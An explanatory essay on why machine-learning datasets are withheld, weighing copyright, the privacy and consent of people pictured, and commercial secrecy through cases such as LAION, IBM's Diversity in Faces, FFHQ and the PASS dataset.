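# Why machine-learning datasets are withheld: copyright, privacy and commercial secrecy

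## Who has a claim on a photograph in a dataset, and how access is limited

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs with captions, from which a computer program learns to recognise or generate similar material. Researchers and companies build many of the largest datasets by scraping, or using software to copy material from websites in bulk. They often limit who can get a dataset, or in what form. Some cite copyright, some cite the privacy of the people pictured, and others give no reason. Photographs show most clearly how copyright and privacy concerns can overlap, because a photographer can own the copyright in a picture of a stranger's face.

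### Three claims on one photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a street, with a passer-by in the foreground, and offers it for sale on a stock-photo site. A scraper later copies it into a dataset. The photographer, the passer-by and the site may each object to that copy on different grounds.

A photographer's claim rests on copyright, a property right in creative works. Its owner can authorise or prohibit uses such as copying, distribution and adaptation. In the UK, copyright arises automatically when a work is created and lasts for the creator's life plus 70 years, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and UK GDPR for photographers* (2019). The photographer is generally the first owner, but an employer usually owns the pictures that staff take at work, and any owner can transfer the right. The current owner, called the rights holder, can permit others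 to use the work by granting a licence, often for a fee or on conditions. The law also allows some copying without a licence, under fair use in the United States and text and data mining exceptions in Europe.

A passer-by in a photograph usually owns no copyright in it. Dataset researchers call this person the data subject, and their claim comes from privacy law, data protection law and rights over their own likeness. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines personal data in *Key data protection concepts* as information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, so a recognisable face can qualify without a name. Consent is a clear signal of agreement that a person gives freely and for a specific purpose, and can later withdraw. It is one of six lawful grounds for using personal data, so an organisation may sometimes proceed without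 it.

The strength of the passer-by's claim can also depend on what people do with the picture. The ICO's *What happens when different organisations process the same data for different purposes* describes a newspaper photograph of a beach on a hot day. The picture is not personal data for the journalist, who has no interest in who the sunbathers are. It becomes personal data when an employer puts it in the file of a worker it shows, who had taken that day off for a supposed funeral. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, more broadly, and count an image of a face as personal data whatever its holder wants to learn from it. A dataset that labels faces by name is clearly personal data under both readings, but a dataset of street scenes is harder to classify.

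In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit association, for using one of his pictures to build a public dataset of almost 6 billion image-text pairs, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. LAION had downloaded the picture from the stock photo site Bigstock. The site's terms of service ban the use of "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to reach its content, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* A site can set such terms without owning the pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in scraped datasets, counts terms that restrict model training as a refusal of consent even where nobody has registered the copyright.

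### Why one permission does not settle the others

People can give permission only for rights they hold. This limit applies to the six standard copyright licences published by the nonprofit Creative Commons, which rights holders use to let anyone reuse a work on fixed conditions. All six require credit to the creator, and some also forbid commercial use or the sharing of altered versions. A photographer who applies one agrees not to assert any privacy or publicity rights of their own that would interfere with that reuse. But Creative Commons warns that the licence does not cover other people's rights, and that users may need to ask those people for permission separately.

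In 2007, Alison Chang, a 15-year-old from Dallas, learned that a casual photo of her at a church car wash was on a billboard in Adelaide. It appeared beside a mocking slogan in an advertisement for Virgin Mobile Australia (Ramasastry, 2007, *When Copyright and Privacy Collide*). The photo had been on the photo-sharing site Flickr under a licence whose main condition was credit to the photographer. The plaintiffs sued for invasion of privacy, copyright infringement and breach of contract. According to Creative Commons, a federal court in Texas dismissed the case against the company in 2009 for lack of personal jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the use had violated Chang's privacy.

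Stock agencies deal with this gap through model releases, in which the person shown permits certain uses. Shutterstock's *Submitter Terms of Service* require photographers to supply releases for identifiable people. Under Getty Images' *Content License Agreement*, however, customers acknowledge that "editorial" pictures, meant for news use, generally come without a release and that they must get one themselves if they need it. If the agency sells the street scene as editorial, the passer-by has probably signed nothing.

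Even a signed release may not be enough for a dataset. Getty Images forbids machine-learning use without special authorisation, and does not promise that the models in its photographs have agreed to such use. A separate Getty Images document for models provides for training machine-learning systems only if the model has signed a particular version of the release. Conversely, a passer-by who is happy to appear in a dataset cannot license the photographer's work.

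The two kinds of permission also differ in how long they last. A Creative Commons licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions, but data protection law lets people withdraw their consent.

### How curators limit access

An access restriction is any limit on who can get a dataset or in what form. The dataset curator, the person or body that selects, filters and publishes the material, has several to choose from. They run roughly from mildest to strictest:

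1. Licence terms. Anyone can download the dataset, but the curator sets conditions on its use. These can be looser than the curator's own wishes. Hong and colleagues describe DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs whose curators intended it for academic research. They released it under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and that licence covers the table of links, not the images.
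2. Gated access. Applicants identify themselves and accept terms before they receive anything. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, found that researchers regularly shared images of faces without so much as a request form.
3. URL-only release. The curator publishes links and captions, and each user downloads the images. CommonPool and LAION-5B, the dataset in the Kneschke case, both take this form.
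4. Altered images. The usual alteration is face obfuscation, which means blurring or masking the faces that software detects. CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but users can switch the blurring off.
5. Extracted features or a trained model only. Features are numbers that a program computes from each example, and outsiders get those, or the finished model, in place of the originals. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give an example from text: Google released word2vec, a tool that represents words as lists of numbers, but never the news articles behind it.
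6. Withdrawal. The curator takes down a dataset that was once available. DukeMTMC, a collection of surveillance footage from the Duke University campus, went offline in June 2019.
7. Non-release from the start. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) mentions two private collections behind early advances in face recognition: 500 million images at Facebook and 200 million at Google.

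This order reflects how little an outsider can get from the curator, which is a poor guide to how well a restriction protects anyone. Paullada and colleagues report that copies of DukeMTMC and datasets derived from it remained freely available after the original was withdrawn. A curator who screens applicants from the beginning may therefore keep more control than one who publishes openly and later withdraws the dataset, even though withdrawal looks stricter than gated access.

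The form of a restriction also doesn't reveal the reason for it. Paullada and colleagues describe how the ImageNet project, which built a widely used collection of labelled pictures, avoided the copyright question by hosting no images and comparing itself to a search engine. Hong and colleagues recount that a developer of LAION-5B used the lack of hosted images to answer a privacy complaint. Someone had found their own medical records through the dataset and wanted them removed, and the developer replied that the hosting website was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

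### Stated and operative reasons

A stated reason is the one an author gives publicly for restricting access. The operative reason is the concern without which the restriction would not exist, whether or not anyone mentions it. Hardt and Recht attribute the closure of the word2vec articles to copyright concerns, which may be the only operative reason. But a company might also want to keep a useful collection from its competitors, and a statement about copyright does not rule that out.

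One way to tell whether copyright, privacy or commercial secrecy is behind a restriction is to ask whether the restriction would remain if only that concern were removed. If it would, that concern was not the actual reason.

A dataset can raise privacy concerns even when copyright is largely not an issue. MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset, drew on a pool of 100 million Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences, and Open Future (2023), a European think tank, saw no apparent breach of the licence terms. However, *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* cites a New York Times investigation in which account details attached to the images made it trivial to identify people who were not public figures.

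Prabhu and Birhane, in *Large image datasets* (2020), report that MegaFace and a similar IBM dataset, Diversity in Faces, disappeared in response to outside investigations. They use the phrase "Creative Commons fallacy" for the belief that an open licence includes the consent of the people photographed. Copyright is an unlikely reason for the disappearances, but a possible one, since open licences still have conditions.

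IBM's dataset contained links to a million Flickr photographs, and some Flickr users were dismayed to learn in 2019 that IBM had used their pictures. Many had presumably chosen the open licence themselves, so copyright infringement was probably not their main complaint. Creative Commons concluded in *Use and Fair Use*, its statement about the affair, that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

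Copyrighted photographs of empty landscapes have no data subject whose consent a curator could seek, provided the captions contain no names or other personal details. If the curator still publishes only links to them, the reason is not privacy but may be copyright, the terms of the site that hosts the pictures, or a wish to keep the collection from rivals.

Privacy concerns can remain even when the people in a dataset have consented to appear in it. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) describes three collections of facial images and videos whose makers worked under ethics committees and obtained informed consent from the people shown. All three prohibit redistribution. People who agree to appear in a research collection have not necessarily agreed to let others pass their pictures on.

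The test fails when either of two concerns would be enough on its own to justify the restriction. Suppose a curator withholds commercial photographers' pictures of strangers, and would do so to protect either the photographers' copyright or the strangers' privacy. Removing just one of these concerns would leave the dataset closed because of the other, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither is a reason for the restriction. Both have to be removed together, and if the curator would then release the pictures, the two concerns jointly explain the restriction.

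There are three main views of why access to datasets is restricted. The first is that copyright keeps them closed, because curators have no right to distribute other people's pictures. The second is that curators cite the photographer's copyright when they are really worried about the privacy and consent of the person in the picture. The third is that curators restrict datasets mainly to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid showing potential claimants what they copied.

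## The view that copyright keeps datasets closed

The argument for this view is that each download of a dataset's image files makes a new copy of every photograph, and copyright reserves copying and distribution to the rights holder. A curator therefore needs permission or a legal exception to share the files lawfully. Without either, the curator has to withhold the files, whatever they think about privacy or competition.

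### Why curators cannot simply ask

Because copyright arises automatically, it covers nearly every photograph on the web. Hardt and Recht make the same point about text and video, and add that treaties protect such works essentially worldwide. A scraper that collects pictures indiscriminately will therefore collect mostly protected ones.

A curator could in principle ask each owner for a licence, but identifying the owners of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion images would take one person more than 11,000 years of uninterrupted work at one minute per image. Scraped datasets also tend to lack the information needed for this search. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* notes that they often record the address of an image file but not the address of the page where it appeared, which makes it hard to find the terms that apply to the image.

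Even the datasets' own licences are often unclear. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, looked up the licences of 40 well-known image datasets and had to record many as unknown.

A US curator could rely on fair use instead of permission. Courts have begun to rule on whether developers may train models on copyrighted works, but a ruling that permits training would not necessarily permit a curator to distribute copies of those works.

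### Collections that curators never released

The news articles used to train word2vec are a well-known example of a withheld text dataset. Google published a list of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, computed from about 100 billion words of the articles, but not the articles themselves. *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (Levendowski, 2018) reports that the news agency Agence France-Presse sued Google for copyright infringement in 2005, and that Google later licensed articles from several global agencies. A licence to show articles on a news site may not include the right to share them with researchers.

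Copyright is therefore a plausible reason for withholding the articles. However, the explanation comes from outsiders, and Hardt and Recht cite no statement from Google.

Film datasets provide better evidence, because their makers explain the restriction themselves. *MAD* (Soldan, Pardo and colleagues, 2021) uses narration that professionals record for visually impaired audiences to match more than 384,000 sentences to moments in 650 films. The collection is about 1,207 hours long. According to *NEST* (Asgarov, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026), MAD's makers withhold the films "due to copyright restrictions" and instead provide features computed from five frames per second.

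Asgarov and colleagues took a similar approach with their dataset of 1,005 full-length films, citing "the inability to redistribute copyrighted raw movies". They release annotations, features and a trained model, along with any films that are in the public domain or have a permissive open licence.

This is close to an ideal test of why the films are restricted, because the same team prepared them all for the same purpose, and the restriction disappears when copyright no longer prevents release. Privacy is unlikely to be the reason, since most people in feature films agreed to be seen by the public. Commercial secrecy is also unlikely, because the team gives away its annotations and its model.

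A legal exemption that helps researchers copy works does not necessarily let them share the copies. Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bought and digitised 5,205 films for *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film*, relying on a federal exemption that lets researchers break the copy protection on discs for text and data mining. That exemption concerns breaking the protection, which is a different act from distributing copies of the films.

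Other curators point to the source instead of supplying the files. *RedCaps* (2021), a dataset of captioned images from the discussion site Reddit, describes the images as "legally owned by Reddit users" and provides only annotations and links. *HAPACT* (2026) gives video identifiers and timestamps for film clips on YouTube, and notes that the footage still belongs to the original rights holders.

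*An Inverse Partial Optimal Transport Framework for Music-guided Movie Trailer Generation* (2024) considers a compromise for sharing its film-trailer dataset. Applicants would sign an agreement and receive features, and perhaps copies of the films at very low resolution or with watermarks. The aim was to balance faster research against "the protection of intellectual property". The watermarks fit the copyright explanation well, because they would make a copy less useful as a substitute for the film without protecting the privacy of anyone in it.

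Some curators may withhold files mainly because similar projects did, rather than because they assessed the legal risk themselves. Asgarov and colleagues list several other video datasets that provide features or video identifiers instead of films, and describe their own release as following an "established convention".

### How exposure grows with size

In the United States, a copyright owner who proves infringement can choose statutory damages, which are sums set by law, instead of proving a financial loss. As of August 2026, section 504(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* (2025) sets these damages at between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. If the infringement was wilful, the court can award up to $150,000.

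These amounts apply per work. Levendowski describes the top figure as a cost "for each infringing copy", but according to the official notes in the U.S. Code, one infringer of one work owes a single award, however many times they infringed it. A curator's potential liability therefore grows with the number of different pictures in the dataset, not with the number of times each is downloaded.

Registration limits the number of works that count toward statutory damages. Copyright does not depend on registration, but owners of US works must generally register before they can sue. Under section 412 of the same statute, they also cannot usually claim statutory damages for infringement that began before they registered, unless they registered within three months of first publishing the work. Owners who register too late can still seek their actual losses and the infringer's profits, but for an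 ordinary web photograph these may be very small.

If 0.01% of the 5.85 billion images in a dataset had qualifying registrations, and a court found that the curator had infringed all of them, the damages would cover 585,000 works. They would total about $439 million at the minimum of $750 per work, and more than $17 billion at $30,000 per work. The 0.01% is illustrative, not an estimate of how many web images have been registered. At a tenth of that share, the minimum would be about $44 million. For a dataset of 100,000 images, a 0.01% share would be ten works, with a minimum of $7,500.

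The total would be lower if a court found that some or all of the copying was fair use, which carries no damages. Each owner can sue only over their own works, so no single photographer could claim the whole sum. The statute also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If the 585,000 pictures came from compilations of 1,000 each, and a court counted each compilation once, the minimum would fall from about $439 million to $438,750.

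Universities and other nonprofit institutions may have additional protection. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a court cannot award statutory damages against teachers, librarians, archivists or their nonprofit institutions if they honestly believed that their use was fair. But the statute gives them this relief for reproducing works, so it may not help a university that also distributes image files. The threat of damages therefore explains caution at a company better than caution at a university, particularly one that keeps its copies to itself.

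### Levendowski's argument about low-risk data

Levendowski, a legal scholar, argues that copyright affects which data developers choose as well as what they release. Developers need large amounts of material, and much of what they would like to use is copyrighted. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, so few can afford to risk a lawsuit. Large companies have other ways to get data. Facebook can use what its users post, and IBM has acquired companies along with their data. A newcomer without these options is likely to use works that are easy to obtain and carry little legal risk.

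Levendowski calls this material "biased, low-friction data". One example is the 1.6 million emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator published in 2003. The emails are not in the public domain, but former employees are very unlikely to sue over them. Developers have used them widely, even though they come from a single Texas company that collapsed under a fraud investigation and do not represent how people in general write.

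Books in the public domain carry no copyright risk, but in 2018 most of them dated from before 1923. Their authors were wealthier, whiter and more Western than today's. Levendowski gives the example of a digital assistant trained only on such books, which would recognize "queer" as an insult but not as a term people now use with pride.

Wikipedia is more recent and has an open licence, but it has a different imbalance. A 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women, although a later analysis put the share at 16.1%. Levendowski found an article of nearly 4,000 words on the American football player Rob Gronkowski, but none on the suffragist and lawyer Stanleyetta Titus.

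Copyright can also make bias harder to investigate. Researchers found that word2vec associated men with computer programming and women with homemaking. Because Google had not released the news articles used to train it, outsiders could not check whether particular newspapers were responsible, or add less biased text and retrain the system.

Levendowski proposes relying on fair use. If developers could train on copyrighted works without permission, they would have less reason to settle for convenient but biased sources. In *Bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use*, Fast Forward Labs (2017) found the legal analysis persuasive but thought Levendowski overstated the benefits, since a set of recent textbooks, for instance, might be no less biased than Wikipedia.

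Levendowski's main examples are texts, but image and video curators also select material by its licence. *The Met Dataset* (2022), a collection for recognising artworks, uses only images in the public domain or under Creative Commons licences. It concludes that there are "no limitations on the distribution and use of the dataset", and credits the creator of each Flickr image.

The organisers of *HLVU* (2020), a research challenge on understanding films, looked for Creative Commons films that they could pass on to participants. Their pilot collection was about 11 hours long. MAD, whose makers share features instead of films, covers more than 100 times as much footage. Copyright may not account for the whole difference, since the two projects had different aims, but the HLVU organisers mention the limited number of films available to them.

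### The objection from published links

One objection to this view is that some of the largest image datasets are public. LAION-5B and CommonPool together contain links to more than 18 billion images, most of them presumably under copyright, and anyone could download the links. An earlier collection, LAION-400M, has 400 million image-text pairs. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) studied it because it was publicly available and developers had widely used it for training. If copyright kept datasets closed, it seems curators would have withheld these first.

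Defenders of the copyright view reply that curators publish links because of copyright. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* observes that an index of links lets the curator avoid hosting any image, "and thus any copyright infringement claim". On this account, copyright restricted the form of LAION-5B's release but did not prevent it.

The reply is reasonable, though links do not remove every risk. LAION had to download Kneschke's photograph while building its dataset, and he sued over that copy. The reply also weakens the original claim. If copyright leads curators to publish links anyone can use to fetch the pictures, it explains who hosts the files better than who can get them. Supporters of the view could also count every outcome as evidence for it, taking withheld files to show that copyright blocks release and published links to show that curators found a way round it.

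Some curators distribute protected material directly, which makes their datasets a better test of whether copyright keeps datasets closed. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) describes Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition dataset from 2007. Anyone can download its image files, although newspapers own the copyright in the photographs. *PACS* (2022) is a public dataset built on short YouTube clips. Its makers acknowledge that YouTube and the channels own the copyright, but believe their own use is fair. Asgarov and colleagues also cite fair use as the basis for collecting some of their films, but they do not redistribute the protected ones.

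Defenders of this view can answer that Labeled Faces in the Wild is tiny compared with a web-scale collection, and that short clips are less likely than complete films to replace the original videos. Size is a less convincing answer for *MONET* (2026), a large image-text dataset with a permissive licence. *MONET* filters out some sources, but states that this is not "a representation of legal clearance" and leaves users to check the terms that apply to their use.

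The missing licences that Chen and colleagues found show how hard it would be to obtain permission for every picture. But the researchers take them as a sign that many dataset developers never consider licensing at all, and developers who have not thought about copyright cannot be withholding datasets because of it.

Copyright therefore affects datasets most clearly when the works are valuable, the owners are easy to identify and a copy could replace a sale, as with feature films. Ordinary web photographs usually meet none of these conditions. Some curators have withdrawn datasets after copyright complaints, but the law alone does not explain why others publish similar material and leave it online.

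## The view that copyright stands in for privacy and consent

When curators restrict pictures they already have a licence to share, copyright cannot be the whole explanation. A second view is that the real concern here is the person in the picture, and copyright only stands in for that concern. People who argue this often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence.

Conflation means treating a photographer's open licence as if it were the consent of the person photographed. It would be evidence of conflation if a curator raised a privacy concern and then answered it by pointing to a licence. Substitution means knowingly using copyright to solve a privacy problem because copyright offers a quicker or stronger remedy. Evidence of substitution would be a copyright claim made by someone whose complaint is about privacy. Pretext means that a curator knows the problem is privacy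 but publicly blames copyright. Alleging pretext accuses the curator of dishonesty, so it requires evidence of what the curator believed, such as internal emails or testimony.

### An open licence treated as consent

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than 200 datasets used to study fairness in machine learning. They report that computer vision researchers, especially those working on face recognition, often discuss consent and copyright together and frequently treat Creative Commons licences as "an all-inclusive permit encompassing intellectual property, consent, and ethics". Fabris and colleagues give examples but do not count the papers that do this, so the survey does not show how common the conflation is.

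One of their examples is Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million faces. IBM created it in 2019 to help researchers study whether face recognition systems learn from a wide enough range of faces. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) describe how they calculated measurements for each face, including nose width, skin colour and a predicted age. The photographs came from the YFCC100M collection. According to *YFCC100M* (2015), it covers 99.2 million photos and 800,000 videos that Flickr users uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences.

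Merler and colleagues explain that they could not simply collect images from anywhere, because "various copyright laws and privacy regulations must be respected". They give several reasons for choosing YFCC100M, including its size, its variety and its many Creative Commons licences. Their software downloaded a photo only if its link still worked and its licence was Creative Commons. They describe no similar check for the consent of the people shown. Fabris and colleagues conclude that the licences apparently settled both the copyright and the privacy concerns. That reading is plausible but not certain, since Merler and colleagues never say that a licence amounts to consent.

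IBM gave privacy, not copyright, as its reason for restricting access to the dataset, though the licences may explain why it thought it could use the photographs. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019), the company said that it had limited access to verified researchers to comply with "privacy principles", and that individuals could opt out. However, Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets* notes that IBM had published no list of its sources, and cites an NBC News report that getting photos removed was almost impossible.

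The photographers had chosen those licences. Greg Peverill-Conti, who took more than 700 of the pictures, said that the people he had photographed had no idea their images were being used in this way, according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*. The chief executive of SmugMug, which bought Flickr after IBM had used the photos, defended the practice. Make Tech Easier quotes his argument that people had in effect agreed to such uses when they chose a Creative Commons licence, but this was true only of the photographers, not of the people in their pictures.

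Creative Commons published its statement on 13 March 2019, the day after NBC News reported on the dataset. It warned that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy and argued that questions about research ethics and surveillance belong in public policy. It also noted that fair use can allow developers to use content regardless of its licence. If so, the photographers could not have protected their subjects just by choosing a stricter licence.

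The Center for Data Innovation's *Copyright Law Should Not Restrict AI Systems From Using Public Data* (2019) quotes the same warning about privacy to defend IBM. The think tank argues that IBM could lawfully distribute the pictures, and that dislike of facial recognition is no reason to change copyright law. Both statements can be right, because the licences deal only with copyright. A photographer later sued IBM under an Illinois biometric privacy law.

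Choosing pictures by licence can also lead curators towards people with a stronger interest in privacy. The makers of MegaFace wanted a collection "free of licensing restrictions" (*The MegaFace Benchmark*, 2015) and also drew on YFCC100M. An earlier paper, *MegaFace* (2015), notes that celebrities are very unlikely to appear because photographs of them do not usually carry a Creative Commons licence. Most of the faces therefore belonged to private individuals. The research project Exposing.ai found signs of the same pattern at IBM, where the ten most common tags in the sample it analysed included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" (*IBM Diversity in Faces*).

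NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, a set of 70,000 faces for training image generators, partly fits this pattern. NVIDIA introduces its removal procedure by saying that, to the best of its knowledge, it included only photos "intended for free use and redistribution by their respective authors". It then promises to protect individuals who do not want their photos included, so it evidently did not think the licence settled everything.

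But the procedure depends on the photographer. People search for their pictures by Flickr username. To have one removed, they must tag it as off limits for computer vision, make it private, delete it from Flickr or change its licence, and then email NVIDIA with the username. Only the Flickr account's owner can make these changes, so a person in someone else's photo has to persuade the owner to make them. *Creative Commons Biometrics* (Harvey, 2022) reports that NVIDIA had removed no photos since releasing the dataset and did not reply when asked whether anyone had opted out.

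A clearer example comes from *Flickr Diverse Faces (FDF)*, a collection of about 1.5 million faces built to train software for anonymising faces. In the documentation for a related dataset, *FDF256*, the "Privacy" section opens with a statement about copyright: the photos "are published for free use and redistribution by the respective authors". The section then offers a script that checks, again by Flickr account, whether the dataset includes your photos.

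Curators who relied on open licences did not always follow their terms. Harvey examined COCO, a widely used dataset for recognising everyday objects, and found that 57,245 of its 59,144 pictures of people had Creative Commons licences. More than 99% of these required users to credit the photographer, and COCO gave no credit. Exposing.ai reports the same omission in IBM's dataset. These curators seem to have treated the licence as permission to use the pictures and paid less attention to its conditions.

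However, crediting photographers can create a privacy problem. Harvey points out that it puts real names next to faces. The name is the photographer's, but with a selfie or a family album it may also identify the person shown. A curator who complies fully with copyright can therefore make the people in a dataset easier to find.

A curator may fail to get consent without having mistaken a licence for it. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) calls that mistake the "Creative Commons loophole", but attributes the general lack of informed consent mainly to research ethics rules that class publicly available data as "minimal risk". A curator who follows those rules may think consent is unnecessary and see the licence as settling only copyright. This explanation fits FDF256 less well, because its makers discuss the licence under the heading of privacy.

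Conflating copyright with privacy and consent also explains openness better than it explains restrictions. Curators who think a licence settles consent have no privacy reason to withhold anything. *FairFace* (2019), for example, used only photos whose licences allow commercial use and altered versions, labelled the faces by race, gender and age, and published the image files. Any restrictions in such cases come later, after someone has objected.

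### Copyright as a remedy for the people in photographs

Someone who finds their face in a dataset may turn to copyright for practical reasons. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a website that hosts an infringing copy. No judge has to approve the request, and the site usually removes the copy quickly because doing so protects it from liability. US law has no comparable procedure for ordinary pictures that invade someone's privacy.

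A takedown notice helps the person in a photograph only if they own the copyright. People usually own the copyright in their selfies because they took them, but they have a weaker case after publishing a selfie under an open licence, which already permits copying on certain conditions. A passer-by in a stranger's street photograph does not own the copyright, and would need the photographer to send the notice or transfer the copyright.

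In the law journal article *Weaponizing Copyright*, Smith includes privacy among the purposes for which people use copyright. Smith says they choose it because nearly everything is under copyright, disputes are expensive, and owners can act without going to court. Another reason is that copyright remedies can suppress content with only limited review under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States.

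The Ninth Circuit's *Garcia v. Google* (2015) is a well-known example of this strategy. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Cindy Lee Garcia accepted $500 to act in a low-budget film called *Desert Warrior*. The producer instead used her footage in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video, with her lines dubbed over. Garcia received death threats after trailers for the film appeared. She sent a takedown notice to YouTube, which Google owns, and asked a court to order the film's removal. She argued that she owned the copyright in her five-second performance.

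A trial court refused the order, but a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit granted it. The order remained in force for nearly 15 months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The 9th Circuit Rights the Balance* (2015). In May 2015 a larger panel of the same court reversed the decision by 10 votes to 1.

The larger panel held that Garcia had no copyright in her performance. The US Copyright Office had also rejected her application to register one, as the First Amendment Coalition notes. Loeb & Loeb's *Garcia v. Google Inc* (2015) explains that the judges saw a "mismatch" between her claim and the harm she feared, because copyright protects people's interests as authors and she wanted protection from threats. She had asked for the order under copyright law, not privacy law. Tushnet's *Garcia v. Google reversed; many sigh in relief* (2015) adds that she might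 have had claims under publicity, defamation or contract law.

A stranger in a photograph would probably have an even weaker claim than Garcia, because they gave no performance. But Garcia's claim restricted the film on YouTube for more than a year before it failed, which shows why people try. McKeown, the judge who wrote the opinion, later warned that a growing number of people use copyright claims to remedy personal harms such as invasion of privacy, at the expense of free speech.

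*Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law* (Levendowski, 2022) defends copyright as a remedy against face recognition. Face surveillance depends on unauthorised copies of photographs, which gives copyright owners a way to challenge it. Other approaches had limited success. Some companies had voluntarily stopped selling the technology to police, but many others still sold it. Some states and cities regulated it, but there was no federal ban. Copyright law already exists, so opponents could use it without waiting for companies or Congress to act.

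The main obstacle is fair use. Some face surveillance companies compare themselves to search engines, which courts have sometimes protected because they use copies for a new purpose. Levendowski replies that these companies operate more like private subscription services, which rarely qualify as fair use. Levendowski also argues that scraping harms the market for licensing profile pictures, which grows as more companies refuse to train on scraped photos. This conclusion is compatible with Levendowski's earlier argument that fair use should cover training on copyrighted works, because courts judge the defence case by case.

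Levendowski's proposal avoids part of the problem in Garcia's case. Garcia was threatened because of what people thought of the film, whereas a face surveillance company has to copy photographs before it can identify anyone. But a court would still ask whether the copying damaged the market for the picture, and an ordinary profile picture may be worth very little. The remedy also belongs to whoever took the photograph, who may not object to the use.

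Lawmakers could close that gap by giving people copyright in their own faces. The law professor Derek Bambauer, quoted in Shostack's *Can copyright help privacy?*, called one such proposal "unconstitutional" and "insane".

NVIDIA's removal procedure for the FFHQ dataset is a small example of copyright standing in for privacy. Flickr users can have a photo removed by changing its licence to one that forbids redistribution or altered versions, even if their reason is privacy. NVIDIA offers this even though Creative Commons licences are irrevocable.

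Substitution explains an access restriction only if a curator limited or withdrew a dataset because of copyright complaints from people whose real concern was privacy. Garcia tried such a complaint against a film, and Levendowski recommends using them against surveillance companies, but neither provides an example of a dataset curator who restricted access in response.

### Whether copyright is ever a pretext

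There appears to be no documented case of a curator who withheld a dataset over privacy and falsely blamed copyright. Harvey comes closest to making such an accusation. The makers of YFCC100M described it as "free and legal to use", which a computing journal summarized as "free and legal for all". Harvey argues that the prestige of the institutions behind YFCC100M provided a "legal smokescreen" for large-scale use of Flickr photos, and suggests that this was perhaps the intention.

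Harvey offers no evidence of what the makers intended. The accusation is also about makers who cited licences to justify publishing a collection, not to explain withholding one.

Curators have a possible motive for using copyright as a pretext. Citing privacy invites the question of why they collected the faces without consent, whereas citing copyright attributes the restriction to the rights holders. But this motive does not show that curators are using copyright as a pretext, and IBM openly cited privacy as its reason for limiting access. A curator who continued to cite copyright after the rights holders had given permission would be better evidence.

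Curators may also write more about copyright than consent for an innocent reason, which is that copyright terms have standard wording and a place to record them. Flickr users can choose a licence from a list when they upload a photo, and software can read their choice. Merler and colleagues could therefore check licences automatically, without contacting anyone. According to Harvey, Flickr had about 467 million items under Creative Commons licences or in the public domain by 2022.

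The metadata for FFHQ lists each photo's title, author and licence, with a link to the licence's text. The metadata for Flickr Diverse Faces is similar. Neither has a field for whether the person shown agreed to appear, so curators can complete the copyright record without coming across a question about consent.

Medical researchers have shown that consent can have a standard form too. Fabris and colleagues describe the form used in the Framingham study of heart disease, on which participants tick separate boxes for taking part in an examination, the use of their data, genetic research, sharing with outside organisations and being told about findings. But medical researchers deal with their participants directly, while the curator of a web dataset usually has no way to reach the people in the pictures. Computer-vision datasets therefore lack a consent field partly out of habit and partly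 because they are made from photographs of strangers.

### PASS, a dataset without people

Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, treat copyright and data protection as separate problems, and see data protection as much the harder of the two. Choosing openly licensed photos can sometimes deal with copyright, but getting consent from everyone in a huge collection is nearly impossible. They also consider blurring inadequate, because people can remain recognisable from their surroundings. To avoid both problems, they built a dataset of about 1.4 million pictures with no people in them.

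The team started with YFCC100M, the same source as Diversity in Faces and MegaFace. About 17 million of its photos had a licence that requires credit but allows commercial use and altered versions. Removing damaged and single-colour images left 10 million. The team then used software to remove images showing faces or bodies, which left 6 million, and took no more than 80 pictures from any one photographer. Paid annotators spent three weeks looking for people the software had missed, along with names, signatures, number plates and offensive material. The team removed the images they flagged, about 2% of the total.

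The team tested PASS as a replacement for ImageNet in pretraining, when a model learns general visual patterns before developers adapt it to a particular task. In 8 of 13 tests that kept the pretrained model fixed, PASS gave better results on new datasets than ImageNet and the other alternatives. Even at mapping the surface of human bodies, PASS nearly matched ImageNet, scoring 64.9 to ImageNet's 65.0. Removing the people from ImageNet also made very little difference to performance on later tasks.

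PASS cannot replace every dataset. Developers can't use it to teach a model about people, and because it has no labels, researchers still need collections such as ImageNet to compare their systems. It also leaves out a large share of ordinary photographs. When the team skipped the step that filters out pictures of people, 57% of the images contained them.

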